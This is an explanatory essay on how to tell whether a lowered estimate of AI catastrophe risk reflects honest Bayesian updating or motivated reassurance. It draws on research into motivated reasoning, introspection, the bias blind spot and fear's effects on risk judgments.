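# Telling honest recalibration of AI risk beliefs from motivated reassurance

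## What separates an honest revision from a comforting one?

A doom estimate, often written p(doom), is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. These estimates vary widely. Yann LeCun, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, put his below 0.01%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts his above 95%. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about which disasters count, what period the estimate covers, and whether it assumes that anyone builds human-level AI.

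Someone who takes a high estimate of AI risk seriously may lose sleep over it, and may later arrive at a lower estimate and feel better. Better evidence may have led to the lower estimate, or the person may have drifted toward it because it was less distressing. These two cases look much alike to other people, and often to the person as well.

Suppose Ruth puts the probability of catastrophe at 30% in January. She then reads several rebuttals of the arguments that had frightened her, follows less AI news, and begins to sleep through the night. In April she says 10%. Has she learned something or talked herself into feeling better?

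### How much evidence the drop requires

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and express it as a number between 0 and 1, so Ruth's credence in catastrophe has gone from 0.3 to 0.1. An update is a change of credence in response to evidence or argument, and probability theory has a rule for how large it should be. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. A probability of 0.3 is odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43.

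The other ingredient is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable an observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule in odds form then reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the idea with American deaths. A randomly chosen American who was alive on 1 January 2000 had a 0.87% chance of dying that year, which is odds of about 0.0088. Of those who died, 57% were 75 or older, compared with 5.6% of those who survived, so the likelihood ratio is about 10. Learning that the person was 75 or older therefore raises the odds of death to roughly 0.089, a probability of 8.2%. Death is still unlikely, but about ten times as likely as before.

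Ruth's odds, by contrast, fell from 0.43 to 0.11, a factor of about 3.9. To justify that drop, what she learned between January and April must be about 3.9 times as likely in a world without an AI catastrophe as in a world with one. The same evidence would take one person from 50% to 21% and another from 5% to 1.3%. Both would have updated by the same amount as Ruth, even though the changes in percentage points differ.

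A likelihood ratio of 3.9 is not very large. Forensic reports sometimes put these ratios into words for jurors, and the National Association of Science Writers' *Helping jurors understand forensic reports* translates a ratio of 4.5 as "weak or limited" evidence. Ruth therefore needs only modest evidence to go from 30% to 10%, and the size of her drop is not suspicious by itself. But she does need some evidence that bears on AI, so the next step is to identify what it was.

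The rebuttals are the best candidate. Their weight depends on how much more likely Ruth was to find rebuttals this good if no catastrophe is coming than if one is. She went looking for them, and almost any claim, even a true one, has a plausible rebuttal. Suppose she had a 90% chance of finding one this persuasive if no catastrophe is coming, and a 60% chance if one is. Finding it then favours safety by a ratio of 1.5, which lowers her estimate of the risk from 30% to 22%. Three rebuttals of that strength, on independent grounds, would lower it to about 11%, close to where she ended up, but three essays restating one objection would leave it at 22%.

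The other two changes in Ruth's life do much less. Once she has stopped reading the news, a month without alarming stories is about as likely in either world, so the silence is worth almost nothing. Better sleep is worth nothing directly, because people sleep no better in worlds where AI will turn out well. (Whether fear had inflated the 30% in the first place is a separate matter.)

Ruth could also respectably answer that the 30% was a mistake. Bayes' rule governs how to update a credence but does not supply the starting one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls this the problem of the priors, and philosophers still disagree about how far anything beyond internal consistency constrains a starting credence. If Ruth discovers that in January she counted the same frightening argument twice under two names, she may lower her figure without new evidence. This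 is also recalibration, because the revised estimate better fits the evidence she already had, but she should be able to say what the mistake was.

### Wanting the truth and wanting an answer

Even if Ruth can produce her rebuttals and they add up to 3.9, the worry remains, because she did the adding herself. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, drew the distinction that most later research relies on, between an accuracy goal, which is wanting the right conclusion, whatever it is, and a directional goal, which is wanting a particular conclusion. Psychologists usually keep the term motivated reasoning for cases in which the directional goal dominates, according to Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review of the field. They add that one person can hold both goals strongly at once. Ruth surely does, since she wants to know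 whether the world is in danger and also wants it not to be.

Kunda argues that people who want to reach a conclusion search memory for beliefs and rules of inference that support it, and try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. If they cannot build one, they give the conclusion up, so they are not free to believe whatever they please. But they do not notice that they have consulted only part of what they know, and that they might have built an equally good case for the opposite conclusion if they had wanted to reach it. Kunda calls this the "illusion of objectivity", a phrase borrowed from two earlier psychologists. So Ruth's good reasons do not show that she reasoned impartially, because a motivated reasoner would have good reasons ready too.

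Kunda's own experiments dealt with a smaller fear: her subjects read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the health risks as serious. Heavy and light consumers did not differ in this way among men. If the women had doubted the article simply because they already thought caffeine harmless, men who consumed a lot should have doubted it too, since they presumably thought the same, though they had nothing to fear from it. This argument depends on an assumption about what the men believed, but the pattern is what one would expect if the threat itself produced the doubt.

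In a later caffeine study by Kunda and B. R. Sherman, the threatened readers rated the research methods as less sound than other readers did, but still distinguished the study's strong features from its weak ones. Their wishes influenced their judgment but didn't fully determine it. That is roughly the size of error to look for in Ruth. Without believing anything absurd, she may have scored a rebuttal at 2 when it deserved 1.3, and made similar errors in the same direction several times.

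Motivation can also affect other steps. Hutmacher and colleagues distinguish between recalling information, choosing what to read, and evaluating what one has read. Ruth is susceptible at all three. The average effect on memory is small. People generally prefer to read things that agree with them, but they sometimes seek out opposing views in order to explain them away, so neither habit alone is much evidence of motivated reasoning. The evidence is clearest for evaluation, so the way Ruth graded the rebuttals probably deserves more attention than her retreat from the news, even though the retreat looks bad.

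Wanting only the truth does not guarantee a good method either. Kunda cites an experiment by Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger in which people who expected to justify their judgments, and so thought harder, let irrelevant details sway their predictions more than other people did.

### Accuracy, soundness and comfort

People who argue about a case like Ruth's often confuse three questions: whether 10% is close to the truth, whether she reached it through sound reasoning, and whether it makes her feel better. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

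By the standard definition, a credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the claim is true, or to 0 if the claim is false. Soundness is how well confidence fits the evidence. On the Bayesian view, a rational person proportions confidence to total evidence, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "a matter of some delicacy" to say what a person's evidence consists of. Two people can both reason soundly and still disagree if they started with different credences or have seen different evidence. Comfort is how it feels to hold a particular credence.

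A motivated estimate can be accurate. Kunda describes an experiment by Ginossar and Trope built on a well-known puzzle, in which a witness says that the car in a hit-and-run accident was green. Subjects learn how reliable the witness is and how common green cars are, and most of them ignore the second fact. Suppose the witness is right four times in five and 15% of cars are green. Bayes' rule gives a 41% chance that the car was green, while someone who ignores the 15% will answer 80%. Ginossar and Trope asked some subjects to answer as though they were the lawyer for the green car company. Those subjects did use the information about how common green cars were, and when green cars were rare their estimates came out considerably lower. Playing the advocate led them to the better method. (Kunda allows that the role may only have made them search harder, without making the search more selective.)

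Anxiety can produce the same mixture. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) asked people to identify which of two patterns had appeared on a screen. One pattern carried a one-in-three chance of an electric shock or, in other versions, of losing money. Participants earned a bonus for correct answers, and their answers did not affect whether they were shocked or lost money. Across four experiments with 1,114 people, average accuracy was 78.1% when the pattern was harmless and 69.8% when it was threatening. Participants were biased towards seeing the harmless pattern, which made them more accurate when it was the one shown, so an observer who looked only at those trials would have overestimated their skill.

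The bias also grew as the patterns became harder to tell apart. This is discouraging for anyone estimating AI risk, because the evidence is far more ambiguous than a tilted pattern on a screen. How much of the effect carries over is unknown, and Engelmann and colleagues warn that its size varies considerably with context.

A sound estimate can also be comforting. Suppose a man has a 30% chance of a serious illness and takes a test that comes back negative for 90% of healthy people and 23% of ill ones. If his result is negative, the likelihood ratio in favour of health is 3.9, his probability of illness falls to 10%, and he sleeps better. His numbers are the same as Ruth's. Nobody would accuse him of wishful thinking, because his relief came after the result and did not influence it. Ruth's better sleep may also have followed her estimate without influencing it. Her relief is a reason to check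 her working, since she had something to gain from the answer, but it doesn't show that her reasoning was biased.

### Why the outcome cannot settle it

We can check most predictions by waiting for the outcome. A weather forecaster who says "30% chance of rain" on several hundred days soon learns whether it rained on about 30% of them. Ruth has made only one prediction, about one future. If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to check her estimate, and if it causes a lesser but permanent disaster, the evidence will come too late to be useful.

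Suppose instead that a hundred years pass safely. Ruth's 10% will then have been closer to the outcome than her 30%, but LeCun's 0.01% will have been closer still, and the lowest possible estimate, zero, would have scored best, whatever the reasons behind it. The outcome also provides little evidence for choosing between Ruth's two estimates. A safe century had a 90% chance on her new estimate and a 70% chance on her old one, a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. That is weaker evidence than she hoped to get from a single good rebuttal, and she has to decide what to do about the risk long before the century ends.

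That leaves how she moved from one number to the other. She can look for signs that motivated reasoning tends to leave and sound reasoning tends not to. Simply asking herself whether she was honest isn't enough, because people generally don't notice this kind of bias at work. The following tests apply equally to someone who goes from 10% to 30%, because people can have motives for alarm too.

- Conservation of expected evidence is the rule that today's credence must equal the probability-weighted average of the credences one expects to hold after seeing new evidence, so a fall that Ruth could have predicted in January needs explaining.
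- A symmetry test compares how far her estimate moves on good news with how far it moves on bad news of equal weight.
- A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change one's estimate, and it counts in Ruth's favour if she named hers before she knew the answers.
- A stability test checks whether she gives the same number when someone rewords the question, presents the arguments in another order, or puts her before a different audience.
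- An external anchor, such as a forecasting aggregate or an expert survey, shows how far she stands from other informed people and in which direction she has been moving.
- In an ideological Turing test Ruth argues for the 30% she gave up, and passes if people who still believe it cannot tell her from one of their own.

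## Can motivated reasoning be detected directly?

Ruth could begin by trying to recall whether, between January and April, the rebuttals persuaded her or she had grown tired of being afraid. She would probably arrive at a sincere answer, but psychologists have been finding reasons to distrust such answers for about half a century.

### Looking inward

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments in which researchers influenced people's judgments and then asked the people what had affected them. The answers were often wrong. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explaining a judgment may rely on a general theory of what causes such judgments, rather than a memory of how they reached it, and name whatever fits the theory. Their explanations are sometimes correct, but only because the theory happens to be correct in that case.

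In their best-known demonstration, passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by about four to one. *The limits of introspection* recounts that they justified their choices by qualities of the fabric. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, no shopper mentioned position, and nearly all denied its influence when the researchers asked about it directly.

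An experiment by Bem and McConnell, which Nisbett and Wilson also describe, is closer to Ruth's case. Participants wrote essays opposing their own views, and those who believed they had freely chosen to tended to move toward the position they had argued for. Bem and McConnell then asked them what they had thought a week earlier. A control group remembered accurately, but the people who had changed their minds said they had thought the same thing all along. If Ruth had not written down 30% in January, she might now sincerely remember never being much above 15%.

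On this account, people report causes accurately when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. A persuasive rebuttal is noticeable and a plausible reason to change one's mind, so Ruth will name it whether or not it was the real cause.

*Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 article in *Philosophy*, disputes the sceptical reading, arguing that people who cite the stocking experiment against introspection have misidentified what introspection is supposed to report on. A shopper might be right that she was thinking about the weave and still be wrong about what tipped her choice. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help Ruth much, because she already knows that she was thinking about the rebuttals and wants to know what tipped her judgement.

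### Why a clean search is so convincing

People readily accept that bias exists, but they tend to think they are less biased than others. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) described eight well-documented biases to 24 Stanford students, using neutral words such as "tendency", and asked how strongly they and the average American showed each one. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Stanford students may have some reason to think they are sharper than average, so a second survey asked 30 students to compare themselves with classmates in the same seminar. It found a smaller gap, 5.05 against 5.85. A third survey, of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport, found a similar pattern.

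The second survey also asked about procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take. The students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on these, although the difference could have been chance. So they were not flattering themselves on everything. They admitted to failings that eventually become obvious to the person who has them, whereas motivated reasoning leaves no evidence as visible as a missed deadline.

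Telling people about a bias did not correct it either. In a follow-up study, participants who had rated themselves better than average read about how that tendency could have affected their ratings. They still insisted that the ratings were accurate and objective.

Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, traces the blind spot partly to the heavy weight people give to introspection when they assess their own bias, even though bias tends to operate outside awareness. Psychologists call this the introspection illusion. It does more harm than a useless check because it leads people to treat finding no bias as strong evidence that they have none. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 50% chance that her reasoning was biased, then searches her mind and finds nothing. If unbiased people find nothing 98% of the time and biased people 95% of the time, her estimate should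 fall to 49%. But if she believes that a search like hers would catch four biases in five, she will lower it to 17%. This effect is likely to be stronger the more conscientiously she searches, since a long search feels thorough.

Pronin notes that people tend to assume they see things as they are, and to infer that those who see them differently must be biased. Once Ruth has decided that she isn't biased, she can also easily attribute the views of everyone who still says 30% to bias.

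### Trying to be objective

Perhaps the remedy is to try harder while reading, instead of looking back afterwards. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge tested something like this in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006). They instructed participants to set their feelings aside and judge the strength of political arguments objectively. They also timed them and had them write down their thoughts.

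Participants with the strongest views and the most knowledge spent 25 to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with, and they used most of the extra time to disparage them. Raters counted six or more disparaging thoughts about these arguments. Participants averaged only about half a thought per argument that tried to improve an opposing argument or criticise one on their own side. Participants with weaker views and less knowledge were more even-handed, but their thoughts still favoured their own side by about three to one.

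These people may well have believed that they were following the instructions. Careful readers are supposed to look for flaws in an argument, and they can't tell from the experience that they would have scrutinized a more agreeable argument less. Ruth may have been careful in the same way, looking hard for flaws in the case for catastrophe and going easy on the rebuttals.

In a study by Seana Coulson and co-authors, people also rated arguments on social and political topics according to what they already believed, but they did not become more extreme afterwards. Their beliefs shifted roughly as Bayesian principles would suggest. *Bayesian or biased?*, by Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, compared people's political beliefs after new information with what an unbiased Bayesian would have concluded. The more analytic thinkers came closer to that benchmark, which suggests that analytic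 thinking does not necessarily make bias worse, as people sometimes fear it does.

Ruth could use the thought-listing method by writing down every objection that occurs to her while she reads and counting the objections to each side. If she finds twelve objections to the arguments for catastrophe and one to the rebuttals, the imbalance may come from motivated reasoning, or the arguments for catastrophe may be worse.

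### Two routes to the same 10%

Researchers call this difficulty observational equivalence because a motivated reasoner and an unbiased one with different starting beliefs would report the same conclusions. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, note that scholars have recognised the problem since at least Koehler's work in 1993. People who start from different beliefs should respond differently to the same information, which can easily look like prejudice.

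An honest person can have good reason to distrust unwelcome evidence. Suppose a reader is 99% sure that a claim is false and then hears an unfamiliar expert assert it. The reader thinks it equally likely that the expert is always right or is guessing at random. Given the reader's beliefs, an expert who is always right had only a 1% chance of asserting the claim, while a guesser had a 50% chance. The reader should therefore conclude that there is only about a 2% chance that the expert is reliable. A second reader, who began undecided about the claim, should leave that chance at 50%. The readers reach different conclusions because they started with different beliefs, not because either wanted the claim to be true or false. *Reasoning about climate change* notes that it can be more reasonable to doubt a source than to conclude that most of what one knows about a topic is wrong.

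Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, review the main habits that researchers take as signs of motivated reasoning: seeking out agreeable sources, rating agreeable evidence as stronger, and thinking up counterarguments to the rest. But someone who wants only the truth will also seek out the sources they find most credible, and those tend to share their views. Druckman and McGrath imagine a climate sceptic who dismisses a scientific report and accepts an article about a climate hoax. The sceptic may be protecting a belief, or may simply trust the newspaper more than the scientists. The final belief is the same either way, but a sceptic who is protecting it needs a reason to stop, while one who distrusts the scientists needs evidence from a source they trust.

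The arithmetic is short. Thaler's *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) models a motivated reasoner as someone who acts as if they had received one extra signal, in favour of what they would like to be true. In odds form, that adds one term to Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio × motive factor

For an unbiased reasoner, the motive factor is 1. Suppose the rebuttals Ruth read justify halving her odds of catastrophe, and her wish for safety multiplies them by a motive factor of 0.52. Her odds fall from 0.43 to 0.43 × 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.11, a probability of 10%. Her friend Sam reads the same rebuttals and only halves his odds, but he started at 18%, or odds of 0.22, so he also ends at 10%. Someone who hears only the two final figures cannot tell which of them is the wishful thinker, because Ruth's motive factor has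 the same effect as a lower starting point.

Little (2025) proves a general version of this in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating*. If researchers don't know people's prior beliefs and have only a rough indicator of their motives, such as party membership, then for any motivated reasoner there is an unbiased one with different priors who would report the same beliefs.

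Ruth stated her starting point, so nobody can explain her 10% by supposing that she began at 18%. But we still can't tell whether her reasoning was motivated. A third reader, Tess, also starts at 30%, honestly judges the rebuttals to be worth a factor of 3.9 instead of 2, and reaches 10% without wishful thinking. As Little and Nunnari point out, even when we know where someone began and ended, we can't say whether the change was correct unless we know how much the information was worth. There is no agreed figure for an essay about AI risk.

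We can't rule out motivated reasoning in Sam's case either. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm* points out that a person's motives may have shaped their earlier beliefs as well as their reading of new evidence. Wishful thinking may have influenced what Sam believed before he saw the new evidence.

None of this shows that motivated reasoning is rare. Druckman and McGrath say there is little clear evidence either way on climate change, and Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the standard study designs often undermine the conclusions researchers want to draw from them. Studies with better designs do sometimes detect it. In *The Heart Trumps the Head*, a study of the 2016 American presidential election, Tappin and other colleagues separated the result people wanted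 from the result they expected. People gave more weight to information that favoured the result they wanted, whether or not it agreed with what they already believed. This is relevant to Ruth because her hopes and expectations also differed in January, so if she was biased toward safety, she was not just defending an old opinion.

### How large could the bias be?

Even if nobody can observe the bias in a particular case, one might still try to estimate its usual size. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who previously studied the brain basis of cognitive bias, made such an estimate for thinking about AI risk in a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong. Herd mainly argues that small biases compound. A person chooses how to frame the question, selects evidence, evaluates it and later remembers some of it. Each stage affects the next, and the people whose opinions that person trusts have gone through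 the same process.

Herd assigns each stage a factor by which it tilts the odds toward the favoured conclusion, then multiplies the factors together. Three of the essay's four profiles appear here.

| Where bias enters | Very careful reasoner | Typical reasoner | Motivated, in an echo chamber | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.5 | Guess |
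| Selecting evidence | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.5 | A meta-analysis supports the 1.9 |
| Evaluating evidence | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.4 | Studies of quality ratings support the 1.12 |
| Remembering evidence | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1.2 | Recall studies, with effects from about 10% down to none or reversed |
| Framing, through other people | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.5 | Guess |
| Selection, through other people | 1.1 | 2 | 4 | Guess |
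| Evaluation, through other people | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.4 | Loosely based on studies of source credibility |
| Memory, through other people | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1.2 | Guess |
| All stages multiplied | 1.55 | 9.01 | 63.5 | Arithmetic |
| Reduced because biases may not all push one way | 1.39 | 6.60 | 44.7 | Guess |
| What an unbiased 50% becomes | 58% | 86% | 97% | Arithmetic |

Herd calls the inputs little better than order-of-magnitude estimates and invites readers to substitute their own. Even the measured inputs require large assumptions to be used in the table. The 1.9 comes from experiments in which people chose what to read, usually from a list of titles, and picked agreeable items almost twice as often as disagreeable ones. Reading twice as many agreeable articles does not double the odds of the conclusion if the articles repeat one another, or if the reader partly corrects for having picked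 them. The 1.12 comes from people rating agreeable evidence about 12% higher in quality, but overrating a study by 12% need not move someone's beliefs 12% too far.

Herd found no usable measurements for framing, which may matter a great deal. Herd compares two published analyses of AI risk. Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for a disaster to occur, multiplied their probabilities and got about 5%, which he later raised to 10%. Nate Soares listed things that must all go right to avoid a disaster, and put the risk above 90%. Herd reports that simply accepting either framing would push a person's estimate heavily toward that end of the range.

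The idea that biases compound is plausible, and the 58% for a very careful reasoner is a useful warning that care doesn't eliminate error. But the table can't be used to correct an actual estimate. If Ruth's 10% reflects the careful reasoner's bias toward safety, the unbiased figure would be 13%. If it reflects the typical reasoner's bias, the figure would be 42%, and if it reflects an echo chamber's, 83%. To choose the right correction, she would need to know how biased she is, which is what she was trying to find out. She would also need to know the direction of her bias, and Herd says that motives in this field could push either way, toward a bright future or toward an identity as someone willing to face doom.

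### What a usable test needs

Observational equivalence is a problem because people can choose their assumptions after the fact. Anyone who wants to defend Ruth's 10% can always find some combination of starting probability and weight of evidence that produces it. A useful test limits which combinations they can choose.

One way to check for motivated reasoning is to record an estimate, and how much a given kind of evidence should change it, before seeing the evidence. If Ruth had written in January that she was at 30%, and that one good rebuttal would lower the odds by a factor of 1.5, then a single rebuttal should have taken her to 22%. If she reported 10% instead, she would have to explain why the rebuttal moved her more than she had expected. Laboratory experiments can go further, because the experimenter knows exactly how reliable the information is. *Learning Together Slowly* (Hill,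 2017) compared people's learning about political facts with Bayes' rule and found that they updated by about 73% of the correct amount, with a modest bias toward what they already believed. Ruth has no reliability figure for the essays she read, so she has to choose one herself, and it is more credible if she chooses it before she knows how it will affect her estimate.

The other way is to vary something that should not affect the answer. An unusual starting belief can explain an unusual answer, but not two different answers to the same question on the same evidence. Lilley and Wheaton (2024) took this approach in a survey experiment on political beliefs. They gave some respondents a fact, such as the murder rate in cities with Republican mayors, and asked what they now believed. They asked others what they would believe if that fact were true. The second group predicted that they would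 change their minds considerably, but the first group did not change theirs, according to the UCLA Anderson Review's summary. Distrust of the figures can't easily explain this, since people who distrusted the source should have been equally unmoved in the hypothetical case. The second group may, however, have wanted to sound open-minded when doing so had no consequences. Similarly, Little and Nunnari vary the order in which people receive the same information, and *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) gives people identical problems with identical signals under two conditions, so any difference in their answers must come from the conditions.

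The cleanest experiment would vary the motive itself. According to Merola's *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, scholars now mostly agree that only this will separate motivated from Bayesian reasoning. But nobody can randomly assign Ruth to hope for a catastrophe. The closest she can come is the stability test. Even if her estimate changes, wishful thinking is only one possible reason, because people also contradict themselves when they are tired or careless.

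### What introspection can still notice

Herd thinks introspection can still be useful. Herd reports sometimes noticing an aversion to engaging with an argument, and often tracing it to feelings about the people who make the argument or to how it would feel if the argument turned out to be strong. This is compatible with most of what Nisbett and Wilson found. They mainly doubted whether people can identify the causes of their judgments, and someone can notice an aversion without knowing how it affected their conclusions.

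If Ruth notices that she closes the page whenever an article turns to a particular argument for catastrophe, she has learned which argument to reread, but not whether avoiding it changed her estimate, or by how much. People also avoid arguments that are tedious or that come from someone they dislike.

Ruth can infer much less from the absence of a flinch than from a flinch. Taber and Lodge's most committed participants spent longer on arguments they disagreed with instead of avoiding them. The rebuttals that soothed Ruth would have caused her no discomfort even if they were weak, so she needs another prompt to examine them. She could make it a rule to write down the best objection to each rebuttal before using it to lower her estimate.

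## Does fear inflate risk estimates, and does calming down correct them?

Ruth could defend her 10% without mentioning the rebuttals. She was frightened in January and now thinks fear pushed her estimate up to 30%. If she is right, calming down removed an error, and the lower figure needs no new evidence about AI. Psychologists have a fair amount of evidence that frightened people give higher risk estimates, but much less that people who calm down end up with accurate ones.

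### Frightened people give higher numbers

Flying is a useful first case because its danger is small and well known. *Evaluating Perceived Probability of Threat-Relevant Outcomes and Temporal Orientation in Flying Phobia* (Mavromoustakos, Clark and Rock, 2016) compared 60 people who rated their fear of flying at 8 or more out of 10 with 55 who rated theirs at 2 or less. Participants imagined themselves in various situations and judged how likely a particular disaster was in each, such as their plane colliding with another five minutes after take-off. The fearful group gave the flying disasters an average probability of 42.5%, compared with 13.1% for the other group.

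The fearful group also gave higher probabilities (20.6% against 10.8%) to misfortunes unrelated to flying, such as lightning setting their house on fire. The groups did not differ reliably on pleasant surprises, such as finding a $100 note in the street, so the fearful group was not giving higher numbers to everything. The fearful group's odds were about 4.9 times the other group's for flying disasters and about 2.1 times for other misfortunes.

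The calm group was closer to the truth than the fearful group, but its estimate that about 13% of take-offs end in a collision was still far too high.

In several other studies, people overestimated only the risks they feared. Mavromoustakos and colleagues cite work by Öst and Csatlos in which people with claustrophobia overrated the chance of claustrophobic mishaps but not of other bad events. Butler and Mathews found that people with generalised anxiety disorder, which involves persistent and uncontrollable worry about many subjects, overrated the chance of bad events happening to themselves but not to other people. In an earlier study of flying, phobic and non-phobic people gave similar estimates of the number of deaths in airline accidents. This complicates Ruth's case, because a doom estimate looks more like a question about airline deaths in general than about her own next flight. But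 she would be among the dead, so it is hard to say which result applies to her.

In *What's the Risk?*, Hengen and Alpers (2019) surveyed 630 people about spiders, snakes and everyday worries, separating the chance of encountering a feared thing from the chance that the encounter goes badly. Fear of spiders was almost unrelated to how likely people thought they were to encounter one (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match), but clearly related to how badly they thought the encounter would go. Habitual worriers, however, also thought everyday troubles were more likely to arise.

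The strongest correlation in the survey, 0.84, was between fear of spiders and expecting to panic on meeting one. That expectation is probably accurate, because people who are terrified of spiders do panic. Fear correlated less strongly with expecting bodily harm, at 0.29 for spiders and 0.50 for snakes. Respondents answered on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and nobody compared their answers with true rates, so the survey shows that fearful people give higher ratings but not how far wrong those ratings are.

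Ruth can still use the distinction. Suppose her 30% combined a 60% chance that someone builds AI capable of causing a catastrophe with a 50% chance that it then causes one. If her fear worked like a fear of spiders, it mostly inflated the 50%. To reach 10% without changing the 60%, she would have to cut the 50% to about 17%, and she should be able to explain why 50% was too high.

A larger problem is that none of these comparisons shows whether the fear or the risk estimate came first. Someone who believes that planes often crash has good reason to be afraid of flying. Similarly, someone persuaded by arguments that AI is very dangerous will probably be frightened as a result, and their fear will match their estimate without having distorted it.

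### Changing the emotion

Researchers can get around this by triggering the emotion in participants themselves. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues ran an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans. They used pilot tests to find news clips about the attacks that triggered fear and others that triggered anger, according to a first-person account reproduced in Schneier's *Security Perception* (2008). According to *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, fear raised people's estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the opposite. The same pattern held for the fear and anger that people already felt. Men gave less pessimistic estimates than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80% of that gap.

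Fear can raise an estimate, so Ruth's account of January might be true. But the result for anger should make her a little uneasy about April. People often stop being afraid by becoming angry, perhaps at the AI companies or at the writers who frightened them. If Ruth did that, her estimate may have fallen because anger replaced her fear.

People in the survey put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack within a year at 20%, and the average American's at 48%, according to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003). Unlike the patients in Butler and Mathews's study, they were more pessimistic about others than about themselves. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) found that living within 100 miles of the site was related to judgments of terrorism risk but not of routine risks such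 as other violent crime. Fear seems to have affected only judgments of the feared risk, although people near New York could reasonably have thought they were likelier targets.

### How fear gets into an estimate

Fear can inflate risk estimates through imagination, because people tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily picture it. In an experiment by Sherman and co-authors, participants who imagined catching a disease thought they were more likely to catch it if its symptoms were easy to imagine than if they were obscure. Carroll found that asking people to imagine an event raised their expectation of it. Mavromoustakos and colleagues suggest that frightened flyers have pictured crashes so often that the images come easily, though they didn't measure this. Ruth may have read detailed stories of an AI takeover and nothing comparable about a future in which AI turns out to be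 manageable. The detail makes the takeover stories easier to picture but less probable, because each added detail is one more thing that has to happen.

People also treat the feeling itself as information. When a judgment is complicated, they may use how they feel about the subject in place of an assessment, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. Dread can be informative, for example when it reflects long experience of a danger. But Ruth's dread came from the arguments she had been reading. If she took those arguments into account and then raised her estimate again because the subject felt ominous, she counted them twice.

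Anxious people notice threats sooner and are more likely to interpret ambiguous things as threatening. *Approaching Cognitive Behavior Therapy For Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Hirsch, Beale and colleagues, 2019) reviews the experiments. In a typical attention experiment, a threatening word and a harmless word appear briefly on a screen, and then a mark replaces one of them. People with generalised anxiety disorder tend to respond faster when the mark replaces the threatening word, presumably because they were already looking there. They are also more likely to interpret a noise in the night as a burglar than as the wind. In one study, people with the disorder practised at home, over ten sessions, with ambiguous stories that ended harmlessly. A month later they were less worried and anxious, so interpreting things as threatening seems to help cause worry. Attempts to retrain attention have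 had more mixed results.

Hirsch and colleagues also describe an experiment in which anxious participants favoured threatening interpretations and ordinary volunteers favoured harmless ones, so the volunteers were not neutral either. If Ruth's recovery has made her more like them, she may have replaced a bias towards seeing danger with the usual bias towards seeing safety.

### When fear produces denial

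In the evidence so far, fear has raised risk estimates, but in the pattern-recognition experiments of Engelmann and colleagues, the threat of a shock or a loss lowered them, especially when the patterns were hard to tell apart. A fifth experiment, which brought the total to 1,714 participants, tested whether the threat mattered or people simply see whatever would earn them money. Half of a group of 600 started with £16 and lost 50p whenever a certain pattern appeared. The other half started with nothing and gained 50p whenever the favourable pattern appeared, so both halves could expect to end up with the same amount. Those facing losses reported more anxiety and were about 14 percentage points more accurate on the harmless pattern than on the threatening one. Among those facing gains, the bias reversed slightly, by about 5 points.

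Paying people to be accurate mostly did not help. In one experiment, raising the bonus for a correct answer from 10p to £8 left the bias at about 17 points. A bonus helped only in a task where people could check their impression by counting coloured dots, and it helped only those who did some counting. The few who said they always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no reliable bias. So a strong wish to be right did not protect people unless they also had something to count, and Ruth has very little she can check that way.

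Fear inflated estimates in a survey about terrorism but deflated them in a screen-based experiment, perhaps partly because the studies made different comparisons. Mavromoustakos and colleagues compared fearful people with other people, while Engelmann and colleagues compared each person's answers when a pattern was threatening with the same person's answers when it was harmless. Both effects could occur in the same person. A nervous flyer may start out greatly overestimating the chance of a crash and still persuade herself that an odd engine noise is nothing.

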